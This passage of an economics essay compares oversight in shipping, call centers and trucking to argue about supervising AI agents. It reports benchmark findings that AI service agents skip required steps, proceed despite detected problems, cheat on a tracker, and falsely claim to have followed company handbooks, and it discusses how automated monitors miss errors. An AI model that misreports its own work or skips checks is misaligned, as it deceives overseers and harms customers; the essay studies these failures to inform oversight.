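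On board, an inspector normally starts with the certificates, and examines the ship in more detail if the papers are not in order, a crew member has complained or something looks wrong. The inspector lists the deficiencies and tells the master to correct them. If any are clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the port can detain the ship until the owner has dealt with them. The authorities then publish the result, which companies can see when looking for a ship to hire and inspectors in other ports can use to decide whether to board.

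Detention costs an owner money even if nothing has gone wrong at sea. RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg* reports more than 77,400 inspections of over 32,470 ships in 2025, or about 2.4 per inspected ship. Inspectors detained the ship in 3.6% of inspections, and a detained ship lost an average of 5.6 days. If a ship earns $15,000 a day, a detention of average length costs its owner $84,000 in lost earnings.

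Suppose a neglected ship has a 12% chance of detention at each inspection and a well-kept ship has a 2% chance. With 2.4 inspections a year, neglect costs the owner about $20,000 a year in additional detentions, so neglect still pays if it saves more than that. If the neglected ship's record leads to five inspections a year, the cost rises to about $46,000. Targeting inspections this way saves inspectors' time and also makes a bad record more expensive. Even so, the owner would save money by cutting an officer's job that costs $80,000 a year.

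### What the inspections achieved

In 874 repeat inspections, Cariou and colleagues found 63% fewer deficiencies than in the same ships' previous inspections. Part of this fall may be chance. Suppose a typical inspector would find four deficiencies on a ship, and an unusually thorough one finds six. If a typical inspector comes next, the count falls by a third even if nothing has been repaired. Because ports target ships with bad results, the ships they inspect again probably include many with unusually high counts. Owners may also have repaired the deficiencies inspectors listed and neglected the rest.

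Accidents would be a better test than deficiencies. Knapp could measure an effect of inspections on the probability of very serious casualties, but not on serious or less serious ones. Mejia and colleagues believe that inspections played a major part in the general fall in accidents, but say this is hard to prove because accident data are poor, investigators can rarely connect an accident to an earlier inspection, and nobody records the accidents that an inspection prevented.

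Port state control probably did limit a race to the lowest standard, because it gave enforcement to countries with different incentives. Mejia and colleagues argue that the separation between the flag state and the port state makes the system credible. A registry loses fees if it drives away a bad ship, whereas detaining the ship helps a port state protect its own coast. The owner can change the ship's flag in a few days, but a ship delivering cargo to Rotterdam must still call there or at a port nearby. Regional agreements make it harder to avoid enforcement by using a neighboring port.

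Inspecting every ship in a trade also means that all owners have to pay for safety, so they can mostly pass the cost on in freight rates. An equivalent for AI agents would be a rule that applied to every firm serving customers in a country, wherever the firm or its agents were based.

Many ships still don't meet the required standards. In the Indian Ocean data, inspectors found at least one deficiency in 54% of inspections, and RightShip's figures for 2025 also show deficiencies in more than half. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* describes a paper by Survitec, which sells safety equipment. The paper found that detentions had risen by about 70% in five years while the number of inspections stayed flat. Most of the detained ships were detained only once, so the increase can't be due to a few repeat offenders.

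Inspectors are also better at checking equipment than behavior. They can test a fire pump in port, but they can't see whether the officer on watch at three in the morning is awake. They have to rely on records of working hours, which a crew can falsify. Similarly, an inspector of AI oversight could easily confirm that a call center has an approval screen, but would find it much harder to tell whether anyone reads it.

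Some customers also inspect the ships they hire. Oil companies vet tankers because a spill can harm the cargo's owner as well as the ship's. Indian Ocean inspectors found no deficiencies in 62.1% of oil tanker inspections and 66.8% of gas carrier inspections, compared with 46.2% of all inspections. This fits the earlier argument that large buyers can audit their suppliers, but it isn't strong evidence, because refrigerated cargo ships did almost as well, at 60.4%, although they were also among the ships more likely to have five or more deficiencies.

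### The tankers that left the system

The shadow fleet consists of tankers that carry oil from countries under sanctions, such as Russia and Iran. It grew rapidly after Western countries restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022. Many of the ships are old, and their owners hide behind companies with no other assets. Some change flags repeatedly or claim the flag of a country where they aren't registered. They can avoid European ports by carrying oil from Russia to buyers in Asia. The ports they do visit can inspect them, but a government that wants the oil has less reason to detain the ship.

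These tankers can earn more than ordinary ones because sanctioned sellers have to pay extra to find a carrier. Thin margins therefore can't explain why owners neglect them. Klein and Leffler's theory explains it better. A hidden owner with a ship close to the scrapyard has no reputation to lose and few future sales to protect, so a high profit today gives it no reason to be careful.

When inspectors do get on board, they can find a ship in poor condition. Finland seized the tanker *Eagle S* in December 2024 on suspicion that its anchor had damaged an undersea power cable. Finnish inspectors then found 32 deficiencies, several of them serious enough for detention. Only the suspected damage gave them the chance to inspect the ship, because it was carrying Russian oil through the Gulf of Finland and had no reason to stop at a Finnish port.

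A firm using AI agents could similarly leave a system of checks if it served clients who didn't care about them. The ordinary tanker trade has mostly stayed within shipping's system of checks because most oil companies, banks and insurers refuse to deal with ships outside it.

### Fewer people watching more machinery

A large cargo ship that sailed with about 40 people in the 1960s might have around 20 today. Some of the reduction came from the engine room, where automatic controls let engineers leave the machinery unattended at night, with an alarm in the cabin of whoever was on call. This is a form of targeted review, since a person looks at the machinery when the software detects a problem. It works well as long as the sensors can detect the fault and the engineer can reach it in time.

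The bridge is a harder case because the danger often comes from outside the ship. International rules allow an officer to keep watch alone in daylight if conditions are good, but require a separate lookout at night. On small ships with few crew, the lookout is often asleep or doing other work.

In a 2004 study of bridge watchkeeping by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, about a third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. The investigators paid special attention to ships on which only the master and one mate shared the watches. They recommended at least one more watchkeeping officer on most ships above 500 gross tons, but the flag state still decides how many a ship must carry. These accidents are good evidence that owners cut crews too far on some ships, although a study of accidents alone can't show how many ships with two watchkeepers sailed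 safely.

Officers also used to work out the ship's position and mark it on paper. Electronic charts now show it continuously. British and Danish accident investigators interviewed officers on 31 ships for a study published in 2021 and found that they valued this highly. But many got little use from the automatic shallow-water warnings, which sounded so often that people silenced or ignored them. A manufacturer can therefore meet a requirement to provide an alarm without giving officers a useful warning.

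### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The Panamanian cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket on June 10, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. The ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

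The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at about noon the day before. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna separated, according to the NTSB. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from earlier data. The autopilot's software could not detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship then drifted off course by an average of half a mile an hour for more than 33 hours.

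The crew had many chances to notice:

| Time on June 10 | What happened | How the crew responded |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 and 18:00 | The chief officer compared the satellite position with Loran-C, an independent radio system | He recalled a difference of only about a mile |
| 18:45 | Radar showed an object where he expected the first buoy | He took it for the buoy, though glare kept him from seeing it |
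| About 19:30 | The master asked whether the ship had passed the buoy | The chief officer said yes and did not mention the glare |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| About 21:45 | The master asked about the next buoy | By the master's account, the second officer said he had seen it |
| About 22:25 | The ship ran aground | |

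The chief officer's comparison is hard to explain, because at a steady drift the two systems should have disagreed by about 14 miles at 17:00. The other officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but always from the faulty satellite receiver. The master checked those plots and an electronic map that used the same data, so one broken cable made all of these checks unreliable.

Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that the crew had also left the depth alarm at zero instead of resetting it to three meters on leaving Bermuda. At three meters, the alarm would have sounded as the ship crossed two earlier shoals.

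The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, an instance of automation bias, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It also blamed the cruise line's inadequate training, the design of the bridge system, and the procedures for using it. In a letter on the equipment, the NTSB linked the officers' errors to the design and to a poor layout of displays. *On Your Watch* criticizes the NTSB for calling the accident a "single-point catastrophic failure", because the gap between where the crew believed the ship was and its actual position had grown for hours, and no single fault could have caused the grounding.

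The second officer had two lookouts that evening, and both reported what they saw. A third would not have helped unless the officer listened. The ship already carried satellite and Loran-C receivers, and software that compared their positions could have raised an alarm much earlier. Similarly, a firm would gain little from hiring more people to review its AI agents if they all judged cases from the agents' own summaries.

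### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships. It covers cargo ships that can operate to some degree without human involvement, including those controlled from shore. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code took effect on July 1, but governments don't have to apply it. IMO aims to adopt a binding version in 2030 and bring it into force on January 1, 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

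Under IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), every autonomous ship should have a human master who can intervene. The master may work from a control center on shore if no one is on board. Remote operators should have at least the qualifications that international rules require of seafarers, plus training in remote work. Unlike Aurora's remote specialists, they may control the vehicle directly. They need "ample time and sufficient information" to understand a situation before taking over, and the ship should enter a safe fallback state if it can no longer operate within its limits.

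The code also deals with several problems that other industries have had with oversight. Alarm systems should produce as few alerts as possible, ideally no more than one per situation. Crew levels should allow for fatigue, and watchkeeping duties should keep people attentive. Operators should keep logs for at least 30 days, with enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, and give them to investigators on request. These are sensible aims, but the code largely lets the flag state decide whether a company has met them.

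The code's rules on crewing and remote operations set no maximum number of ships per operator. An IMO working group agreed in 2023 that one master could be responsible for several ships "under certain conditions" but left the conditions for later, according to IMO's summary of the meeting. Two years later, nobody had discussed them in detail. Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft prepared with other governments and seafarers' organizations, suggested postponing the question to a trial period after the code's adoption. In May 2026 IMO's working group ran out of time to plan the trial period, and IMO put the planning on its December agenda.

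In the meantime, each flag state can set its own limit. A control center that runs several ships needs a separate crewing document for each one and a joint plan for all of them. Every flag state involved has to approve the plan, so a strict state could block it. An owner could avoid that by registering the whole fleet under a lenient flag.

Keeping one operator's desk staffed around the clock takes about five people. If each costs $100,000 a year, again an invented figure, the desk costs $500,000 a year, which is $250,000 per ship if an operator supervises two ships and $125,000 if an operator supervises four. A registry that allowed four would save owners $125,000 per ship each year compared with one that allowed two, much more than the cost of the extra officer on the small coastal ship.

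The code contains some protection against this. A ship's autonomous safety certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state should issue another only if fully satisfied that the ship complies. If a control center approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may need to review the approval. Trials so far are small. Japan's current program uses four ships and two control centers.

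Port inspectors may find it harder to make up for a lenient flag state with autonomous ships than with ordinary ones. They enforce binding international rules, and the autonomous ship code won't be binding for at least five years. They can also inspect only what comes into port. If a ship arrives in Rotterdam while its operators work from another continent, inspectors can examine its cameras, engine and certificates. But to learn how many other ships those operators are watching, they would have to rely on the flag state or on the classification society that certified the control room.

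## Evidence from call centers

Mistakes in call centers are harder to count than accidents on the road or at sea, because a customer who is wrongly told they can't have a refund may believe it and hang up. The large outsourcers also earn better margins than truckload carriers, so call centers help separate the effect of thin margins from the effect of unnoticed errors.

### How supervisors checked human workers

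Before AI, a supervisor listened to a few of each worker's calls and scored them on a form. *LogiDebrief* (2025) describes a US emergency call center whose staff reviewed 3.32% of calls by hand, or 2,000 to 2,300 a month. This is similar to the figures given by companies that sell monitoring software, which have an interest in saying that supervisors hear very few calls, but the emergency service has nothing to sell. Nationwide, the share in such centers is often below 10%. In commercial call centers, the share is typically less than 5%, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026).

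The samples are small because listening to calls takes time. Each review at the emergency center took 11.5 minutes on average, so the monthly sample kept two or three people busy full time. Reviewing every call would have taken nearly 80 people. At the $18 wage in the earlier worked example, an 11.5-minute review would cost $3.45, most of the $5.00 that the firm charges for a case.

A small sample of calls can reveal a worker's habits but will usually miss rare mistakes. Suppose a worker takes 1,000 calls a month and gives a wrong answer on ten of them. A supervisor who hears 33 of the calls has only a 28% chance of hearing any of those mistakes. The supervisor would quickly notice, though, if the worker skipped the identity check on every third call.

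A firm can learn more by sampling an AI agent's calls than a single worker's, because one agent can take the calls that hundreds of workers used to share. If the agent errs once in 100 calls, a sample of 2,000 will contain about 20 errors, enough to estimate its true error rate at between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. But reviewers would have heard only about 3% of the calls, so almost all the wrong answers given to customers would remain uncorrected.

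### What the client pays for and what it can see

Outsourcing contracts commonly set targets for handling time and customer satisfaction, and clients may pay by the hour, by the call or by the resolved case. As an invented example, suppose a client pays $2.00 per call and a worker costs the outsourcer 20 cents a minute. An eight-minute call costs $1.60 and leaves a profit of 40 cents. Spending two more minutes checking the customer's order history would eliminate that profit. If the worker skips the check and gives a wrong answer, and the customer calls again, the outsourcer earns another 40 cents on a second eight-minute call.

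Paying per resolved case removes part of this problem. A second call now costs the outsourcer $1.60, so the two extra minutes are worthwhile if they prevent a repeat call more than a quarter of the time. But the contract has to define "resolved", and the easiest definition is that the customer doesn't get in touch again within a week or so. Under that definition, the client pays in full for a customer who gave up after a wrong refusal.

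Outsourcers with healthy margins are also tempted to skip the check. One that made a dollar on each call would save the same 40 cents. It would have more to lose if the client found out, but clients can measure speed much better than accuracy, because phone systems time every call and customers rate only some of them. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed service chats on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, and customers had rated 17% of them.

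Ratings also measure how customers feel about an answer, which may depend little on whether it was right. Someone who receives a refund they weren't entitled to will presumably give five stars. The client can ask for recordings, but a wrong refusal can sound professional.

Taobao's pay rules show how hard it is to reward careful supervision of AI. Alibaba pays its service workers, who are remote gig workers, a fixed amount per chat multiplied by a coefficient for service quality. But for chats simple enough for the AI agent, pay depended on the number of chats, whether or not the worker had to step in. A worker watching the agent therefore seems to have had little financial reason to intervene early. An outsourcer or its client could easily write the same terms into a contract.

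### An AI service agent at work

An AI service agent answers the customer, confirms their identity, looks up the account, finds the rule that applies and acts on it, for instance by issuing a refund. If it can't help, it hands the customer to a person. *𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, which sells service agents, gives the example of a bank customer who disputes a card payment. The agent may have to find the right policy across several documents, freeze the card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in the correct order. Sierra's test is built around such requests and gives the agent 698 documents to search.

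A firm can check an AI agent before it changes a record, while it is talking to the customer, or after the conversation. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested the first kind of check in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using small programs that compare a proposed action with the company's rules and records. One program blocked the cancellation of an airline booking unless the fare, timing and insurance made it eligible. The programs cost almost nothing to run because they don't use an AI model.

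Four such programs raised a cheap model's success rate on simulated airline requests from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second trial gave nearly the same gain. Almost all the improvement came from the cancellation rule, which blocked 161 actions, all correctly. Another rule was right only 5% of the time, so a firm has to test its rules as well as its agent. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once. The checks added little in a retail test where the company's software already rejected invalid changes.

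Alibaba checks its agent during the conversation. Monitoring software follows each chat and passes it to a worker if the agent can't handle the request or the customer becomes frustrated. The worker can also watch the chat and take over unprompted. This is targeted review, and unlike the remote assistance for Aurora's trucks, it doesn't rely on the agent to ask for help.

### How often the agents get it right

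Customer support is still difficult for AI agents. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 simulated business tasks. A system passed a task only if it met every requirement, including leaving the records in the correct state. All three researchers work at Salesforce, which also sells service agents. The systems' overall success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. On the 125 customer support tasks, the average was 56.4%, about 21 points below the next-hardest area. That average includes some small and old models, but even the best system for support passed only 68% of these tasks.

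The agent's replies are a poor guide to what it did. In 650 runs, about a tenth of those with a graded reply, the reply passed but the task failed. One agent put a $15.50 order through twice. Its reply was fine, and it used the right tools in the right order. The only sign of the error was the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

Agents are also inconsistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system overall, averaged 85.5% across three rounds but passed only 78.2% of the tasks in all three. It also cheated most often on Gray Swan's tracker, so a high success rate doesn't mean an agent needs little oversight.

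Test results are improving quickly. When Sierra launched its banking test in March 2026, the best model completed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed. By December the best score was 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*. Phone agents have improved even faster. The top score on simulated calls in Sierra's *𝜏-voice* rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for agents that handle the same requests in writing. Many phone agents fail early in the call, when they mishear a name or email address and can't confirm who the caller is.

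These scores are unimpressive, even though firms that sell benchmarked products may choose tests that favor them. The tests are probably harder than ordinary work, since many real customers only want to track a parcel. An agent that fails a third of the benchmark tasks could still handle the great majority of its calls correctly.

A later test of phone agents suggests that callers are bad judges of accuracy. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that people liked a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live best overall, although it completed only 74.6% of its tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the highest completion rate, 94.7%, but cost $4.80 per hour of incoming audio, compared with $1.50 for the Gemini model. A call center that looked only at price and customer ratings would choose the Gemini model, which failed about one task in four.

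In *MANTRA* (2026), 76% of agent failures involved skipping a step that the company's manual required, typically looking something up before making a change. An agent can also skip a step without failing. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline agent that received full marks for its result although it never confirmed that a cancellation had gone through. The customer was fine that time, but the same shortcut would do harm if the booking system failed.

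Asking the agent whether it followed the rules doesn't help much. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) reports that in nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the company handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Some agents carried out the required check, found a problem and went ahead anyway.

### Handing a customer to a person

In the customer service tests in *MANTRA*, the most common forbidden action was transferring a customer to a person when the agent should have handled the request. This mistake does the customer less harm than failing to transfer someone who needs a person, but it costs the firm more. A supplier that earns a fee for each case its agent resolves alone has a reason to make transfers rare, including the ones customers need.

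Alibaba's experiment is the best field evidence on how handovers turn out. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise its AI agent on simple chats while they continued to handle harder ones themselves. Another 345 workers handled everything without the agent. Wang and colleagues compared the 11,069 chats that the agent started with similar chats that people handled from beginning to end:

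| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length | Rating, out of 5 | Repeat contact within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software passed on a request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software passed on a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points, weak evidence |

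People took over almost two-thirds of the chats, which made those chats longer, but the rest took so much less time that the average length of all the simple chats fell by 16.8%. Ratings fell by 0.41 points, while the share of customers who came back with the same problem didn't change significantly.

Workers who took over from the software after a customer had become frustrated replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions than workers in other handovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers thought the conversation was already lost. Being paid per chat may also have discouraged them. Workers who stepped in on their own usually did so earlier, and their customers were less unhappy. This is a reason to give supervisors time to watch, but that time is hard to justify in a budget because they would spend most of it watching an AI agent that was doing fine.

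In the experiment, the supervising workers also gave more attention to their harder chats, which became slightly shorter and earned slightly better ratings. Across all chats, service became 3.2% faster, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. However, the agent handled only a small part of the work and was much weaker than current ones. A firm that used the freed time to cut staff would presumably lose this benefit.

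### Whether companies cut too many people

Deep cuts to service staff are a warning sign for oversight, because the staff who take over from an AI agent are the people most likely to discover its mistakes. But a company can cut service staff without cutting oversight, for instance if it hires reviewers at the same time.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case. In 2024 it announced that AI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and shares in Teleperformance fell sharply, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight, resulting in "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person.

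Klarna's reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new scheme had two freelance agents at the time and that Klarna still wasn't replacing most employees who left. Klarna had also never stopped using human agents. It still used outsourced ones, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, and when the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the chatbot in 2024, it quoted documents and quickly passed him on to human support. Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks within two weeks, and the trade journalist March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, presented the change as a refinement of the AI strategy.

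ITPro's *‘Digital first, but not digital only’* reports that Siemiatkowski later described a future in which customers pay extra for "VIP" service from people and everyone else deals with AI agents. It also cites a survey in which 40% of British respondents said they would pay a monthly fee for human contact. Such a market could work because customers can usually tell whether they are talking to a person. Review of an AI agent's decisions would be much harder to sell because customers can't see it.

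The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. It expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased, according to The Market Online. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes how managers offered overtime and told team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized and told Information Age that its assessment had been wrong and the jobs were not redundant.

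The 45 jobs were less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-center jobs, and the pressure on the bank came from staff and their union, not from customers leaving. Staff could see that the bank's claim of falling call volumes was false. A company with few people left on the phones would have fewer employees who could notice this. The bank also had to pay for the extra calls itself, whereas an outsourcer paid per call would have earned more from them.

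Surveys suggest that deep cuts are uncommon. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20% had cut staff because of AI. Another 55% had kept staffing stable while serving more customers, and 42% of organizations were hiring specialists to run their AI systems. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or planned to by early 2027, and that 63% were shrinking their frontline staff gradually by not replacing people who left.

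The 20% and 31% figures seem to come from the same survey, and the higher one includes planned layoffs, so the difference doesn't show that layoffs were accelerating. The 63% figure may matter more for oversight. A company that shrinks this way announces nothing that a union can fight or a newspaper can report, so it has no public decision to reverse if it cuts too far.

In December 2025, Gartner forecast that half of the organizations expecting major AI-driven staff cuts would abandon those plans by 2027. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had attributed cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. Both are predictions, not counts of companies that have changed course. A Gartner analyst said that the wider economy had influenced most of the recent cuts. If so, some of the rehiring may reflect better business rather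 than disappointment with AI.

In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, conducted in February and March, 87% said it was essential that companies using generative AI offer a way to reach a human agent. Half said that AI made their interactions easier. These answers don't show how many customers would pay more or change suppliers for access to a human agent.

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank give some support to the view that markets correct excessive cuts. Klarna changed course a little over a year after its boast about 700 agents, and the bank did so within weeks. Both serve their own customers and have a valuable brand to protect, so they had stronger reasons to act than an outsourcer whose name the caller never hears. They also reacted to visible problems, such as longer queues and poorer conversations, and a company can fix those while still having an agent that misreads its refund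 policy.

### Errors that customers don't notice

No public field study appears to have counted how often AI agents wrongly refuse refunds or claims. In the Alibaba table, customers gave much lower ratings when the agent finished a chat alone, but they were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues conclude that customers disliked the agent's style and that it solved their problems about as often as people did. They may be right, but customers who gave up wouldn't come back either, so wrongful refusals could be hard to detect in this data.

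Simulated tests are more informative because the researchers know the correct result. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, 78% of the cheap model's failures left the records wrong without an error message. Some of those errors favored the customer, such as canceling a booking when the rules didn't allow it. An airline would eventually find such losses in its accounts.

Other failures leave the customer with less than they are owed. On the tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* that included explicit prohibitions, the agents obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. So in about three-quarters of the failures, the agent did nothing forbidden but still got the job wrong or left it unfinished. Some of those failures would annoy a customer at once, but others, such as a missing credit on an account, would go unnoticed for months.

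The cheap rule-based checks would miss a wrong refusal because they run when the agent is about to change a record, and a refusal doesn't change one. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the airline test includes requests the agent must refuse as well as requests it must carry out, so a researcher can count wrong refusals. A company could get closer to such a count by making the agent record a reason for every refusal and having software compare that reason with the order and the policy. This would be easy to build, but the company would have to pay for a system that finds money it owes customers.

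Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds of $30 each. Sixty customers accept the refusal, so the shop keeps $1,800 it owes them. The other 40 complain and get their refunds, and each complaint costs $10 to handle, which leaves the shop $1,400 better off. If each lost customer costs the shop $50 in future profit, it loses money overall only if more than 28 of the 100 customers leave. An outsourcer paid per call would also earn money from the 40 complaints.

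Most shops probably don't want to cheat their customers, and a pattern of wrong refusals could cause a scandal. Some customers also contest refusals, as one did successfully after Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. But the figures show why a shop might not look for wrong refusals, even if it could easily afford to.

### Scoring every conversation

Many call centers are switching from having supervisors score a small sample of calls to having software score every call. A language model reads the transcript and fills in the same sort of form. When the agent is an AI, the model can also read the record of the tools the agent used. The checker in *Willful Disobedience* derives rules from the agent's instructions and checks that record against them, which is how it detected the unconfirmed cancellation.

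Using software to flag conversations could help reviewers find many more errors. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations contain an error, and the software flags 80% of those and 2% of the correct conversations. People would have to review 2,780 conversations, 800 of which would contain an error. Sampling at the emergency center's rate would give them 3,320 conversations, about 33 of which would contain an error. However, if the software wrongly flagged 10% of the correct conversations, they would have to review 10,700.

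Published tests show that such scoring can go wrong. When *LogiDebrief* tested Llama 3.2 on emergency calls, the model's success rate fell from about 78% to 42% as the calls got longer. Llama 3.2 is now old, and current models would surely do better. But a better model may not fix the problem found in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, where a conversation received the opposite verdict after the researchers changed only the worker's name, from a woman's to a man's. If a customer's name can have the same effect, the software might overlook wrong refusals more often for some groups of customers than for others.

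Software that reads only the transcript also can't check whether a refusal was correct. That requires the delivery date, the customer's payment record and the current policy, and the outsourcer may not give the client's software access to all of them. If the scoring model and the agent misread the policy in the same way, the resulting wrong refusals will get good scores.

A client can avoid both problems by using test customers. It could place a few test orders, have an AI model request refunds that the policy clearly allows, and count the refusals. Banerjee and colleagues use a small AI model to play the customer in their own tests. If an agent wrongly refuses 2% of valid requests, a client that sends 200 test requests has a 98% chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal. The client wouldn't need access to the outsourcer's records, but it would have to disguise the test accounts so that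 the outsourcer couldn't treat them specially. A client that gains from wrong refusals has little reason to run these tests, but a regulator or consumer group could run them.

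## Legal requirements for monitoring and human review

A regulator that found AI agents wrongly refusing refunds could order every firm in the market to have people check refusals. Some firms would welcome the order. A firm that reviews refusals when its rivals don't has to pay for it out of its margin, but if its rivals have to review them too, customers end up paying most of the cost through higher prices.

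### How a mandate is meant to work

In the worked example, if only one firm adopts targeted review, it loses six cents of its 20-cent margin. If the law requires every firm to adopt it, the price eventually rises from $5.00 to about $5.06, and customers bear the cost instead. The mandate can therefore work even if managers care only about money.

The law has to apply to every competitor. A rule that covered only call centers in the United States would push work to places like Manila. The law would have to cover anyone serving American customers, much as port state control covers foreign ships that enter a country's ports.

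A mandate also makes cheating more rewarding. It keeps the price at $5.06, so a firm that secretly skips review keeps the gain until someone notices, whereas without a mandate competition would soon take that gain away. Suppose the firm handles a million cases a year and has a harm share of 5%. Skipping review saves it $60,000 and costs it $42,000 in additional errors, for a net gain of $18,000. If inspectors visit one firm in 20 each year and detect the evasion half the time, the firm has a 2.5% chance of getting caught, and only a fine above $720,000 would deter it. That is more than three years' profit, and the firm might close instead of paying. If inspectors visited every firm once a year, a fine of just over $36,000 would be enough.

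A mandate therefore needs a duty that inspectors can check and penalties that make evasion cost more than compliance. It must also require the act that prevents the harm, because firms will meet the measured requirement as cheaply as they can and may make up the lost time or money elsewhere.

### The electronic logging mandate

A US rule on truck drivers' working hours is a good test of all three conditions. Drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and must then rest for 10. From 1938 they recorded their hours in paper logs, which a transportation secretary called "virtually impossible to verify", according to IIHS's *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books*. A driver paid by the mile and a carrier with a thin margin could both gain from a false log.

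An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. Nearly all trucks have needed one since December 18, 2017, and inspectors began enforcing the rule strictly on April 1, 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier and were competing with small carriers that could exceed the limits on driving hours and hide it. The small carriers fought the mandate "vigorously", the researcher Alex Scott told FreightWaves in *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*.

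The Department of Transportation expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether the mandate made the roads safer, using about four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. The comparison group was eight large carriers that already had the devices. The mandate changed little for these carriers, so changes in their records presumably reflect the economy, the weather or policing.

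The federal mandate for monitoring devices in trucks improved compliance with the limits on drivers' hours. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations afterward. But they also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes frequently. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

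An earlier version of the study, *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (2019), used simpler before-and-after comparisons as well. The researchers' own summary, MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, gives the changes in weekly averages between roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018:

| Type of carrier | Unsafe-driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | +43.4% | +11.6% |
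| Two to six trucks | +18.6% | Roughly the same rise |
| Large carriers with their own trucks | +6.5% | Slight fall, not significant |

These raw changes aren't adjusted for growth in freight or in the number of small carriers. After adjusting for both, the researchers still found no improvement in small carriers' crashes relative to large carriers'.

Drivers who earn by the mile had a good reason to speed up. Someone who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles an hour would have to average more than 65 to cover the same distance in 11 hours. The mandate also stopped some driving that may have been less dangerous than it looked. Heavy Duty Trucking quotes the researchers' argument that drivers over the hours limit were already "extra cautious", because a crash outside legal hours would expose them to serious liability.

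The crash result is weaker evidence against the mandate than it appears, because the official forecast was modest. About 548,500 large trucks were in police-reported crashes in 2024, according to Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved*, and the forecast reduction of 1,844 crashes is about a third of 1% of that number. The effect would be larger among small carriers and in the more serious crashes that federal records cover, but a study that ended less than nine months after the mandate began could easily have missed it. Scott and colleagues' findings do count against a large safety benefit, and the rise in unsafe driving plausibly explains why there wasn't one.

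### The critics and the later record

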